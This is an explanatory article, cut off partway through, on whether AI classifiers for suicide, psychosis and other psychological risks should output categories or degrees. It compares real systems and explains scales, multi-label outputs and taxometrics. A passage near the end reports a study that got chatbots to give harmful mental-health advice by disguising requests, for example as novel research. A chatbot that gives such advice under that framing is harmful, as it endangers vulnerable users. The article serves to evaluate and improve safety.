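# Categories or Degrees: How AI Harm Classifiers Should Represent Psychological Risk

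## What a psychological harm classifier does, and where categories and degrees enter

A harm classifier is a model that detects whether a defined harm is present in a message or conversation, or rates how strongly it is present. AI chatbot companies use classifiers for many kinds of content, including hate speech and sexual material. A psychological harm classifier checks users' messages for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, disordered eating or emotional dependence, and sometimes checks the chatbot's replies for signs that they are making matters worse. No human team could read every conversation. According to *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in 2025 that more than 1.2 million users a week had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

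Whoever builds such a classifier has to decide whether it should output a category ("suicide risk" or "no suicide risk"), a degree of risk, or some of both. Psychiatrists have long argued over the same choice in diagnosis, such as whether depression is a condition that a person has or lacks, or something everyone has to some degree.

### Beside the chatbot

The classifier is usually a separate model from the chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. It flags possible suicidal thinking and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional.

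*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement in Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Ash's classifier has no access to the chatbot's internal state or its replies. A fast model first flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, with many false alarms, and a slower language model then checks those flags. If the check confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns. The banner can appear while Ash carries on an ordinary conversation, for instance with someone who mentions having been suicidal years ago.

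This independence also helps when the classifier fails. In an audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed suicidal or self-harm content in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own in 77 of those.

A flag can also bring in other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief notice that includes none of the conversation.

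### One message, several records

A user who types "I wish I wasn't here" may be stuck at a dull party, lying in a hospital bed, or wishing to be dead. Krishnan and colleagues use this sentence as an example of passive suicidal ideation, a wish not to exist without any plan to die. They contrast it with a message from someone who has the means at hand and has picked a night.

Earlier messages may show which reading is right. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier processes each message together with all previous turns and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. Flagged messages go to a second, slower step that separates risk requiring action from merely ambiguous disclosures. This system could label our message "self-harm" or "safe", with nothing in between.

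Other designs would record it differently. On the four-level scale that Krishnan and colleagues use (Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt), it belongs under Ideation if the wish is not to exist. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses five levels, from "None" through "Early Signs" and "Suicidal Thought" to planning and action, so a rater would have to choose between two neighbouring levels that the four-level scale combines. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues extract sixteen facts about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, nearly all with a language model, and then apply fixed rules. If the model cannot determine whether the message contains a crisis signal, the system treats it as containing one and requires the reply to include a crisis resource.

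### Four places where the choice arises

These systems differ in more than the number of categories they use. "Categories or degrees?" combines four questions that it helps to consider separately.

| Place | Question | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent structure | How do people really differ? | By degree, with no natural break |
| Labels | What may an annotator record? | One of four severity levels |
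| Model output | What does the classifier return? | A probability between 0 and 1 |
| Action | What can the system do next? | Show a helpline banner, or do nothing |

Latent structure is a fact about people. Suicidal people may form a distinct group, or everyone may sit somewhere on a gradient, and a designer cannot decide which is true. The other three are design decisions. The answers in the table all differ, but they don't contradict each other.

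Such mixtures are common. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, treats the severity of personality disorder as a dimension. But *The ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* points out that a clinician who enters the code has to decide first whether the patient has a disorder at all and then whether it is mild, moderate or severe. A yes-or-no condition can also be given a probability. For example, a doctor who has only heard a patient's symptoms may put the chance of pregnancy at 30%. Similarly, a classifier might sensibly return a probability even for a condition that turned out to be a true category, because a few lines of text leave the answer uncertain.

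Lyu and colleagues combine categories and degrees in a single label. Their system grades distress and impairment as none, mild, moderate or high, and uses the higher grade as the severity. If a crisis signal is present, the system sets the severity to "crisis" regardless of the grades, and it uses that label only in this case.

### Nominal, ordinal and continuous scales

The usual terms for these choices come from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A nominal scale only distinguishes things, like the numbers on players' shirts. An ordinal scale also ranks them, like the hardness of minerals, but doesn't show how far apart the ranks are. On an interval scale, equal intervals represent equal differences, as with degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale adds a true zero. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* matches each scale with a suitable average: the most common value for nominal data,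 the median for ordinal data, and the ordinary mean only for interval and ratio data.

Wysa, another mental-health chatbot, provides an example of nominal categories. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), Wysa's therapists assign each user message a risk category, and the categories include harm towards others, "no risk" and prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate the chatbot). Harm towards others and prompt injection are different kinds of risk, and neither ranks above the other.

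The levels from Indicator to Attempt are ordinal. If a developer numbers them 1 to 4, a user who sends one message at level 2 and another at level 4 averages 3, which is Behavior, though neither message was at that level. Averaging also relies on the unproven assumption that the step from Indicator to Ideation is as large as the step from Behavior to Attempt.

A continuous scale can take any value in a range, such as 0 to 1, but equal distances on it do not necessarily represent equal changes in what it measures. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 on a risk score may reflect a smaller or larger change in the person than a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

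Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object in particular to software that uses it to guide the choice of analysis. The scheme is still useful for checking what a number means. For example, the *Text Moderation* documentation from Hive, a company that sells content classifiers, describes some outputs that run from 0 (benign) to 3 (most severe) and others, such as spam, that can only be 0 or 3. A spam score of 3 means only that spam is present. A developer who compared the two kinds of score directly would rank spam alongside the most severe content Hive detects.

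### Which harm, how severe, and how sure

A classifier can represent the type of harm with nominal categories, but it needs at least an ordinal scale to represent severity. The two are easy to confuse when a list of categories looks like a ranking by severity. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines one category for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, another for a speaker's own intent, and a third for instructions. These are different kinds of content, and one text can belong to several. Each category also covers suicide, cutting and eating disorders, so a developer cannot tell from the output which of these the user is talking about.

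A system can also rate the degree of each harm separately. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) rates conversations on 13 graded dimensions, including whether the chatbot plays along with delusions and whether it promotes dependence. The framework is designed not to merge them into one severity scale.

Then there is confidence, which many people mistake for severity. Google's *Safety settings* page for its Gemini models offers a pair of sentences: "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." A classifier might be surer that the punch counts as unsafe content, though a reader may find the slashing worse. Google's *Safety and content filters* documentation describes a service that returns both numbers. In one sample output, a text has a probability of 0.95 of being dangerous content, which Google labels high, and a severity of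 0.43, which it labels medium. (Neither filter has a category for self-harm.)

OpenAI's moderation service gives each category a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI defines as the model's confidence that the content belongs there. Krishnan and colleagues tested how well this score works as a measure of severity. A psychiatrist rated 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide on their four-level scale, and the researchers divided OpenAI's scores into the same four levels. The scores separated the two lower levels from the two upper ones well, with an F1 of 0.860 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Across all four levels, weighted equally, F1 fell to 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. Of the 54 posts the psychiatrist rated as Ideation, 21 had scores in the Attempt range. The researchers chose the cut points by hand, so better ones might narrow the gap.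 Still, one would expect this pattern, because a model can be almost certain that a passive wish to die concerns self-harm, and a high score is then correct under OpenAI's definition.

### The case for categories

Someone eventually has to use a classifier's output to choose between discrete actions, such as showing a banner or not showing one. Sonuga‐Barke (2022), in *‘If it don't fit, don't force it?’*, makes the same argument about psychiatry. He argues that because clinicians have to separate people who would benefit from an intervention from those who would not, dimensional models "inevitably collapse into binary judgements". He adds that these judgements seldom rest on one scale of symptoms. Clinicians also consider how long the symptoms have lasted, whether they fit the patient's age and how much they disrupt daily life, and then match the whole pattern to a known type. A diagnosis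 conveys all of this information, most of which is missing from a single severity score.

Categories also make rules enforceable. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services, which is a duty that either applies or does not. (The same law calls for evidence-based ways of "measuring" suicidal ideation, and Krishnan and colleagues take it as a reason to grade severity.)

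A clear class is also easy to audit. Because Lyu and colleagues apply fixed rules to sixteen facts, they could check all 393,216 valid combinations before using the rules, and anyone can recompute a verdict afterwards. For comparison, they had a language model judge the same conversations directly from the text of the rules. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the model judged that 55 needed one. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a crisis resource, it found one in 54.

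Traceable decisions can still be wrong, though. The rule-based system raised false crisis alarms in 48.1% of the cases where a false alarm was possible, compared with 28.4% for the judge. After one revision, it blocked replies to 16% of borderline test prompts, up from 6%. The rules let the researchers trace this increase mostly to a reworded prompt for extracting facts, combined with the policy of treating uncertainty as danger.

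### The case for degrees

Doctors sort blood pressure into categories even though it is a continuous quantity. *A Dimensional Diagnostic Strategy for Depressive Disorders* acknowledges that this helps, because a shared definition lets doctors apply trial results to their own patients. But sorting into categories also discards information. If a system cuts a risk score at 0.5, it puts 0.51 in the same category as 0.99 and in a different one from 0.49.

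That matters more because there is often no natural break at which to make the cut. *Problematic features of episode-based definitions of depression* notes that scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, show no discontinuity at the customary threshold of 10. In *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022) describe a similar problem in DSM-IV, an earlier edition of the American diagnostic manual. Lahey helped choose its thresholds for childhood behaviour disorders. When the team plotted the number of symptoms against impairment, almost every plot was a straight line, with no bend to mark where the disorder began, but they still picked a threshold. People who fall just short of such thresholds are often substantially distressed, and a yes/no label hides this. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 183 articles that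 tested for distinct kinds and consistently favoured dimensions.

Reducing a scale to yes or no can also make a measurement less stable. Lahey and colleagues report on parents who rated nine symptoms of depression in 288 children twice, one to two weeks apart. With ratings from 0 to 3, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.83. It fell to 0.74 when the researchers reduced each rating to present or absent. They also derived a yes/no diagnosis from the ratings. A small change in one answer is enough to move a child across the diagnostic threshold, and only 34.6% of the children who qualified the first time qualified again.

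Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlexGuard* that a yes/no classifier fixes one definition of harm, while platforms differ in how strict they want to be and may change their standards over time. They sorted 4,000 test items into five severity levels and moved the line between safe and unsafe. One leading classifier, Qwen3Guard, lost 19.2% of its F1 on user prompts between the strictest and loosest settings, even with a threshold tuned separately for each. Their own model returns a category and a score from 0 to 100, and a platform adjusts its strictness by moving the threshold (to 20, 40 or 60, for example). FlexGuard does not cover self-harm, so its argument applies to psychological risk only by analogy.

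The two sides are partly discussing different parts of the table. Lahey and colleagues write mainly about how people differ and how to measure it. Sonuga-Barke writes about action, and he allows that the conditions themselves may be dimensional. Their real disagreement is over how far the yes-or-no form of the action should also apply to labels and outputs. Sonuga-Barke worries that if researchers speak in dimensions and clinicians in categories, findings will stop passing between them. A reviewer who receives only "0.62" from a classifier might share that worry. But once an annotator has recorded only "yes" or "no", no later step can recover the difference between two people who were both marked "yes".

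The evidence on how well annotators can use a graded scale poses problems for both sides. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the two raters, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, chose the same category for 81 of 94 items but exactly the same severity for only 59. Their severity ratings were within one level of each other on 89 items.

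## Choosing which harms to record, and about whom

Before choosing between categories and degrees, a designer has to decide what the classifier should rate. Given a conversation about suicide, it could rate how harmful the text would be to a reader, how much danger the user is in, or how harmful the chatbot's reply was. The designer also has to decide whether to base each rating on a single message, a whole conversation, or everything a user has written over several weeks. A rating of "severity 3" can mean different things depending on these two decisions.

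### Harmful text, a person in danger, or a bad reply

Harmful text can come from someone who is not in danger. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, part of the documentation for its Azure AI Content Safety filter, grades text about self-harm from 0 to 7 and gives a sample for each level. In the level 3 sample, someone whose friend has died by suicide describes self-loathing and thoughts of self-harm, and asks for advice. In the level 5 sample, someone tells another person to kill themselves and calls them worthless. Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. The ranking makes sense on that definition, since a forum would want to hide the taunt and leave the request for help visible. A clinician, however, would probably worry more about the grieving friend than about the bully.

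Problems arise when a developer uses the number for another purpose. Microsoft also offers a shorter scale, which merges neighbouring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6. On that scale, the request for help drops to 2, the same level as a sample sentence about Oedipus blinding himself. A mental-health app that used this number to decide when to show a helpline would be unable to distinguish a grieving user's request for help from a student's sentence about Greek tragedy.

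Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that Meta releases for other developers, also classifies content. NVIDIA's model card for it defines the self-harm category as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. A user who confides that they think about dying does none of these things. Llama Guard could therefore label that message safe, correctly under its definition, and an app relying on it would miss someone who might need help.

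Whether a chatbot's response is harmful can depend on the message it answers. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to include the user's message when they check the response, because "That sounds like a good plan" may be harmless or terrible depending on the plan. When they check the user's message, they have to leave the response out.

A model that recognises a crisis may still respond to it badly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested language models on both tasks. Of three models that sorted users' messages by type of crisis, GPT-4o mini agreed most with human experts. Five models, including GPT-4o mini, then answered the messages, and GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Its own replies had the lowest average, 4.55, and GPT-5 nano's had the highest, 4.94. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the result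 is a good reason to test detection and replies separately.

### Message, conversation or user

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a suicide attempt. A month later, they write that their family would be better off without them, and later in the same conversation, "I've found someone to take the dog." The chatbot replies with a cheerful checklist for rehoming a pet.

| What the classifier judges | Message alone | Whole conversation | All the user's conversations |
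|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of the text to a reader | None | None | None |
| Risk to the author | No sign | Serious | More serious still |
| The chatbot's reply | Helpful | Misses a warning sign | Misses a more serious one |

Only the harmfulness of the text stays the same throughout, so a content filter can work well on single messages, but a classifier of personal risk often can't.

Existing systems differ in how much of a conversation they read and label. Llama Guard 4 reads the conversation but gives a verdict on the last message only. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter on single messages without context. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, which reads a complete therapy conversation and returns one set of labels for all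 of it. Where a dataset contained conversations, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues joined the user's messages into a single text and dropped the chatbot's messages.

Szoke notes that a short exchange may not contain enough to separate real risk from a figure of speech, but that the one sentence that matters can be easy to miss in a long conversation. Chatbots also seem to do worse in long conversations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap.

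The best unit to label, such as a message or a user, probably depends on the harm. A person can state an intention to die in one sentence. Emotional dependence is more of a pattern, and one remark about preferring the chatbot to people could be a passing compliment. The choice of unit also changes how common a harm appears. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

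Comparing such figures takes care, because counts in different units can also define the harm differently. In OpenAI's figures on suicide, the count of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the count of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent.

### What companies record

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes three areas of psychological harm: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI's detailed guides to these areas, which it calls taxonomies, describe the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want, so they cover both the user's state and the chatbot's behaviour. One user can show signs of several harms, so OpenAI's counts for the three areas overlap.

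The boundaries involve some judgement about degree. The mental health taxonomy includes psychosis and mania, but also "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". The emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy engagement from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Both distinctions could be put on a graded scale, but OpenAI's published figures only record whether or not users and messages show possible signs.

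OpenAI did not give depression its own area, reasoning that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form. That is a reasonable way to prioritise emergencies, but a severely depressed user who is not suicidal fits none of the three areas.

OpenAI uses another set of categories to test replies, including two new ones, emotional reliance and mental health (isolated delusions, psychosis and mania). *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies in each category that avoided disallowed content. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273 on the mental health test, compared with 0.874 on an older test for self-harm intent. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.933, respectively. The low starting score partly reflects OpenAI's decision to build the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, but the new category still gave it a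 way to measure improvement.

Suicide and self-harm are the only psychological harms for which Anthropic describes a classifier that reads users' conversations. It is meant to find moments when "further resources could be beneficial", which is a little different from finding people in danger. This is why it also flags fiction about suicide. A novelist may be well, but a helpline banner is only a minor interruption, and some people use fiction to write about themselves. For delusions, Anthropic evaluates the chatbot instead. One Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the model being tested, and another grades whether the tested model encouraged the delusion.

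General moderation services offer developers a fixed list of harms, but they report them in different forms:

- **OpenAI's moderation service** has 13 categories. It returns a yes or no for the whole text, a yes or no for each category, and a confidence score for each category.
- **Llama Guard 4** writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the next. It gives no severity.
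- **Azure AI Content Safety** gives a severity level for each of four harms: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

Developers can ask OpenAI to score the user's input and the chatbot's output separately. But the output score still describes content, so it should not serve as a grade for the reply. A careful refusal can trigger a flag just because it mentions the harmful subject. Reliability also varies between categories. OpenAI reports scores of 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

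A Llama Guard verdict can also come with a confidence score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a page about the previous version, explains that this score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. A developer can set a threshold on it. The score covers the whole text, so a message that violates two categories does not get a separate score for each.

### Several harms in one message

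Another user writes, "I hate myself every time I eat, and lately I keep thinking I'd be better off dead." An annotator might reasonably mark both disordered eating and suicidal thinking. How the classifier turns its internal scores into probabilities determines whether it can also mark both.

A typical neural classifier first computes a raw score, z, for each label. A softmax can convert these scores to probabilities by calculating e^z for each label and dividing by the total for all labels. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Alternatively, each label can have its own sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which uses only that label's score. Each label is then a separate yes-or-no decision, and several can be yes, which is called multi-label classification.

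With made-up raw scores for the message above, the results look like this:

| Label | Raw score | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Suicidal thinking | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Psychosis | −3.0 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| No harm | −2.0 | 0.01 | Not needed |

At a threshold of 0.5, the sigmoids report both harms and the softmax reports only disordered eating. The problem gets worse if the user adds another sentence about food that raises the raw score for disordered eating to 4.0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The softmax probability of suicidal thinking then drops from 0.37 to 0.08, although the user has taken nothing back. The sigmoid probability stays at 0.82.

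A softmax is appropriate when the labels exclude each other, as the severity levels of a single harm do. A designer can combine the two approaches by allowing a text several harm labels and giving each harm exactly one level. Azure's output has this form. Microsoft notes that one text can count as both sexual and violent, and each category has its own severity.

Multi-label data takes more work to collect, because annotators have to consider every harm for every message. If they mark only the most obvious harm, the model will be trained as if the others were absent and will learn to miss them.

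Many newer detectors are language models that follow written instructions, so their designers use the prompt, rather than a softmax or sigmoids, to decide whether a text can receive more than one label. Arnaiz-Rodriguez told the models to choose the one label that best fitted the whole text, which forces a single answer much as a softmax does. Llama Guard's designers instead tell it to return a list of labels.

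Allowing several labels helps only if each harm has its own label. OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and Azure all put eating disorders under self-harm. In our example, all three could correctly apply the self-harm label without showing that the user has two problems, which may need different kinds of help.

### Three detectors built on categories

The crisis filter that Nelson and colleagues tested comes from Verily, a health technology company. Its first stage detects whether a message shows any crisis, and its second assigns one or more of eight categories: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviours, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others.

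For the main test, the researchers used language models to generate 1,800 messages, half of them crises, and two clinicians checked the labels. The first stage caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the others. In the second stage, sensitivity (the share of real cases that a detector catches) ranged from 0.917 for eating disorders to 0.992 for violence. The filter was better at detecting a crisis than at identifying its type, and 88 of the 898 messages that reached the second stage had at least one wrong or missing category.

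The test was fairly easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, and the harmless ones concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and test results, which a filter is unlikely to mistake for suicidal intent. The researchers also tried 794 messages written by people, from the suicide and self-harm part of a general content-safety dataset. The first stage still caught 98.2% of the crises, but the share of harmless messages it passed fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. Verily funded the study and employs all but one of its authors, so an independent test on real conversations would be useful.

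ASTRA checks conversations for four behaviours by the user (thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting and misuse of the tool) and four by the AI therapist (handling self-harm badly, handling threats to others badly, flirting and being rude or otherwise inappropriate). To test ASTRA, three clinicians wrote 100 conversations, about half of them with subtle signs of risk. ASTRA, which at the time used a version of GPT-5, gave a yes or no for each behaviour. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

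Szoke reports an accuracy of at least 0.90 for every behaviour, but sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00. Sensitivity was lowest for rude or inappropriate therapists, in the second batch of 50 conversations. The published rates imply that 11 of the 50 contained this behaviour and that ASTRA missed five of them. It raised no false alarms, so it was still right about the other 45, an accuracy of 0.90. When a harm is rare, a detector can therefore miss nearly half the cases and still have high accuracy.

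The choice of whom to assess mattered here too. ASTRA found every user who showed thoughts of self-harm, but only 74% of the therapists who responded badly to such thoughts, perhaps because a user's words may reveal the risk directly, whereas judging a reply also requires a standard for what the therapist should have said. All these figures are rough because there were so few examples of each behaviour.

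Arnaiz-Rodriguez used messages from existing datasets, some written by people and some synthetic. Three of the six categories concern danger to oneself or others: suicidal ideation, self-harm and violent thoughts. The other three are risk-taking, anxiety crisis, and substance abuse or withdrawal, and a seventh label marks texts that show no crisis. The researchers drew 206 texts from about 239,000 for human experts to label and 2,046 for GPT-4o mini. In the larger set, GPT-4o mini labeled 60% of the texts "no crisis" and 19% suicidal ideation. It labeled only 21 texts as violent thoughts and 19 as risk-taking, too few to say much about either.

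Some of these labels also require a bold guess about the author. One text asked how to cause ringing in someone's ears, and GPT-4o mini labelled it "violent thoughts". The author may have been planning to hurt someone or may have been curious about tinnitus, and a single message isn't enough to tell which.

The experts mostly disagreed over whether there was a crisis at all, and seldom over which type it was. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. This looks like a disagreement over degree. Two people can agree that a user is anxious but disagree about how severe the anxiety must be to count as a crisis, and they can't record that they nearly agree if they can only choose from a list of categories.

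### Harms that are not on the list

A list of named categories has one great practical advantage, which is that anyone can check what is missing.

| System | Suicide and self-harm | Disordered eating | Psychosis | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's taxonomies | One area | Not named | Named, with mania | Named |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Three categories, by type of content | Inside self-harm | Not named | Not named |
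| Llama Guard 4 | One category | Inside self-harm | Not named | Not named |
| Azure AI Content Safety | One category | Inside self-harm | Not named | Not named |
| Verily's filter | Two categories | Named | Named | Not named |
| ASTRA, user's side | One category | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | Two categories | Not named | Not named | Not named |

A developer who needs to detect psychosis can see at once from such a table that the standard moderation services are the wrong place to start. Nobody could draw up a table like this for systems that returned only a "risk score" between 0 and 1.

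The gaps affect which messages a service catches. Nelson and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation service on Verily's messages and counted a message as caught if the service flagged it for any reason. It caught 92% of the messages about violence, 70% of those about self-harm and 68% of those about suicide. It caught only 21% of those about psychosis, which is not on its list, and 10% of those about neglect. The researchers expected uneven results because OpenAI did not design the service for all eight harms.

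OpenAI lists disordered eating under self-harm, yet the service caught only 27% of those messages. A listed harm can still go undetected, particularly when it is one example within a broader category. A designer who cares about disordered eating should give it both a separate label and a separate test result, because the average for self-harm could look acceptable even when detection of disordered eating is this poor.

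Chatbot replies show a similar pattern. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a study by Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca, who tried to get eight chatbots to give harmful advice about 16 conditions. The researchers sometimes stated a fictional user's intentions openly and sometimes disguised the request, for example as research for a novel. Most of the chatbots refused to give harmful advice about suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found few safeguards. Their protections often failed on other conditions, including eating disorders and substance use. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81% on sensitive mental health questions, while Claude did best overall.

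The safeguards also did not match the level of danger. Canca noted that some models were more cautious about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published policies on suicide and self-harm, but these did not explicitly cover many of the other conditions.

The study's results are consistent with the companies having protected against the harms they had listed and neglected the rest, but they can't quite establish it. The study tested chatbots' replies to people who were deliberately trying to get round the safeguards, and a chatbot may fail such a test even if a classifier beside it has the right category. Still, the improvement on suicide suggests that attention to a named harm helps. The study itself also depended on a list of categories, because the researchers could only find the weak spots by going through the conditions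 separately.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) has since acknowledged part of the problem, which is that most evaluations had focused on emergencies and left a gap in knowledge about other mental health conversations. The new benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, is meant to cover a wider range of conversations.

A longer list would cover harms that a shorter one misses, but each new category is another chance to be wrong. Although ASTRA was at least 90% accurate on every behaviour, 22 of the 100 conversations contained at least one error. Rare categories also provide too few examples for a proper test, as happened with risk-taking.

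A graded rating of general distress could catch some people whose problem is not on the list. HiTOP, which describes mental illness through graded dimensions, includes broad dimensions of this kind above its narrower ones. But an app could not use a general rating to decide whether to suggest an eating-disorder service or a suicide helpline. The rating would also miss harms that don't feel distressing at the time. A person in a manic episode may feel wonderful, and so may someone who has given up their friends for a chatbot. A general rating therefore works better alongside named categories than in place of them.

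Someone also has to keep checking for harms that the list leaves out. The expert panel behind Arnaiz-Rodriguez's categories added risk-taking after noticing that statements about dangerous behaviour fit none of the existing categories. Halfway through the ASTRA study, a rater noticed that the instructions did not mention harm to minors, and the researchers widened a definition to include it. Reviewers who see only the conversations that a classifier flags are unlikely to come across a harm it was not designed to detect, so they also need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

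## Testing whether a condition differs in kind or in degree

A condition can have a name even if the people who have it don't form a distinct group. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, contrast cats and dogs, which differ in kind, with tall and short people, who differ only in degree. "Tall" is a useful word even though no particular height separates tall people from short people. The dispute over depression is about whether people who have it differ from others in kind or only in degree. Taxometric analysis is a family of statistical tests designed to distinguish between these two possibilities.

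Whether a condition differs in kind or in degree also gives clues about its causes. Ruscio and Wang explain that a difference of degree can come from many influences that add up, such as genes and stressful events. A difference in kind suggests either one specific cause or a combination that pushes people over a threshold.

### Meehl's question

The method goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* (1965) begins with a familiar situation in medicine. A doctor notices that certain symptoms tend to occur together and suspects a new disease. No laboratory test for it exists yet, and no single symptom is conclusive, because some patients have the symptom without the disease and others have the disease without the symptom. The doctor therefore needs another way to find out whether the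 disease exists.

Meehl used the word "taxon" for a real group of this kind. A taxon exists regardless of where people draw a cutoff, unlike a class such as "everyone who scores above 10 on a depression questionnaire". Typically, its members share a cause that everyone else lacks, such as a germ or a gene. His example was schizotypy, a vulnerability to schizophrenia that he suspected some people had and others did not. He later wrote in *Bootstraps taxometrics* (1995) that the choice between categories and dimensions is "not a matter of convention or preference".

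A plot of everyone's symptom scores can show one hump even when there are two distinct groups, because the scores are noisy and noise easily merges two humps into one. Suppose two groups are equally large, the scores in each follow a bell curve, and the group averages are two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). That is a big difference, yet the combined plot has a single, flat-topped hump. Meehl therefore looked at how the symptoms vary together.

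### Why a mixture of two groups produces a peak

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that depressed people are a distinct group, and that two symptoms of depression, insomnia (x) and loss of interest (y), are unrelated both within that group and among everyone else. Among depressed people, for example, the worst sleepers have lost no more interest than the rest. In a sample that contains both groups, the symptoms will still covary, because someone who sleeps badly is more likely to be depressed and therefore more likely to have lost interest.

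The size of this effect follows from a little algebra. Let P be the share of the sample that is depressed. Call the average scores x₁ and y₁ in the depressed group, and x₀ and y₀ in the other. Because the symptoms are unrelated within each group, the average of x times y in a group is simply the product of its two averages. For the whole sample, then:

- the average of xy is Px₁y₁ + (1 − P)x₀y₀
- the average of x is Px₁ + (1 − P)x₀
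- the average of y is Py₁ + (1 − P)y₀

The covariance is the average of xy minus the product of the other two averages. After multiplying out and cancelling, this leaves

cov(x, y) = P(1 − P)(x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀)

The last two factors are the differences between the groups, which stay the same however many people from each group the sample contains. Only P(1 − P) depends on the mixture. If the groups differ by 2 points on each symptom, the covariance is as follows:

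| Share of sample in the taxon | P(1 − P) | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

To use this, a researcher needs samples that mix the two groups in different proportions, but doesn't know who belongs to which group. Meehl's solution was to rank people by a third indicator, such as hopelessness, and cut the ranking into slices. If there is a taxon, the least hopeless slice contains almost none of its members and the most hopeless slice contains almost only members. A slice in between has an even mixture, and the covariance of insomnia and loss of interest peaks there. If depression is a matter of degree, no slice mixes two groups, and the covariance stays roughly level across the slices.

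The peak also shows where to set the cutoff, because Meehl proved that a cut at that level of hopelessness sorts the fewest people into the wrong group. A dimension has no such point, so anyone who wants a threshold has to choose it on other grounds.

### Three procedures and one index

Researchers now usually run several procedures on the same data and check whether they agree. Ruscio and Wang describe three common ones:

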